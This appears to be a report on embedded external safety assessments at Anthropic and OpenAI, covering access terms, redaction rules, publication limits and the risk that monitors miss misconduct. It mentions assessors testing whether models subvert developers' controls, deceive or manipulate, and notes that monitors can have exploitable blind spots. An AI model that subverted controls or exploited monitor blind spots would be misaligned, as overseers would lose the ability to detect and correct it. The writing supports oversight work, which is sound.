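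*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

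OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable.

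Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff will be able to read raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and to use some of their own tools. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

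NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get employee-level access, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work.

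The publication terms look better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Under the new agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

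OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes sense for a blind spot that someone could exploit, as long as the developer stops relying on the faulty monitor in the meantime.

Assessors from outside the company may still have to use the developer's own models to label transcripts. At ten minutes per transcript, one person working full time for six weeks could read about 1,400, so a team with a large archive will probably need a language model to select or label transcripts. If the secure environment offers only the developer's models, the assessors may inherit the blind spot they are trying to find. They should be able to bring in a model from another family and choose some unflagged transcripts at random.

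METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closest to a direct search for missed cases. It will examine misconduct in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This includes failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within agreed limits and have access to both the transcripts and the monitoring records, which could let it compare what the monitor flagged with what the model did, at least for this training run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors.
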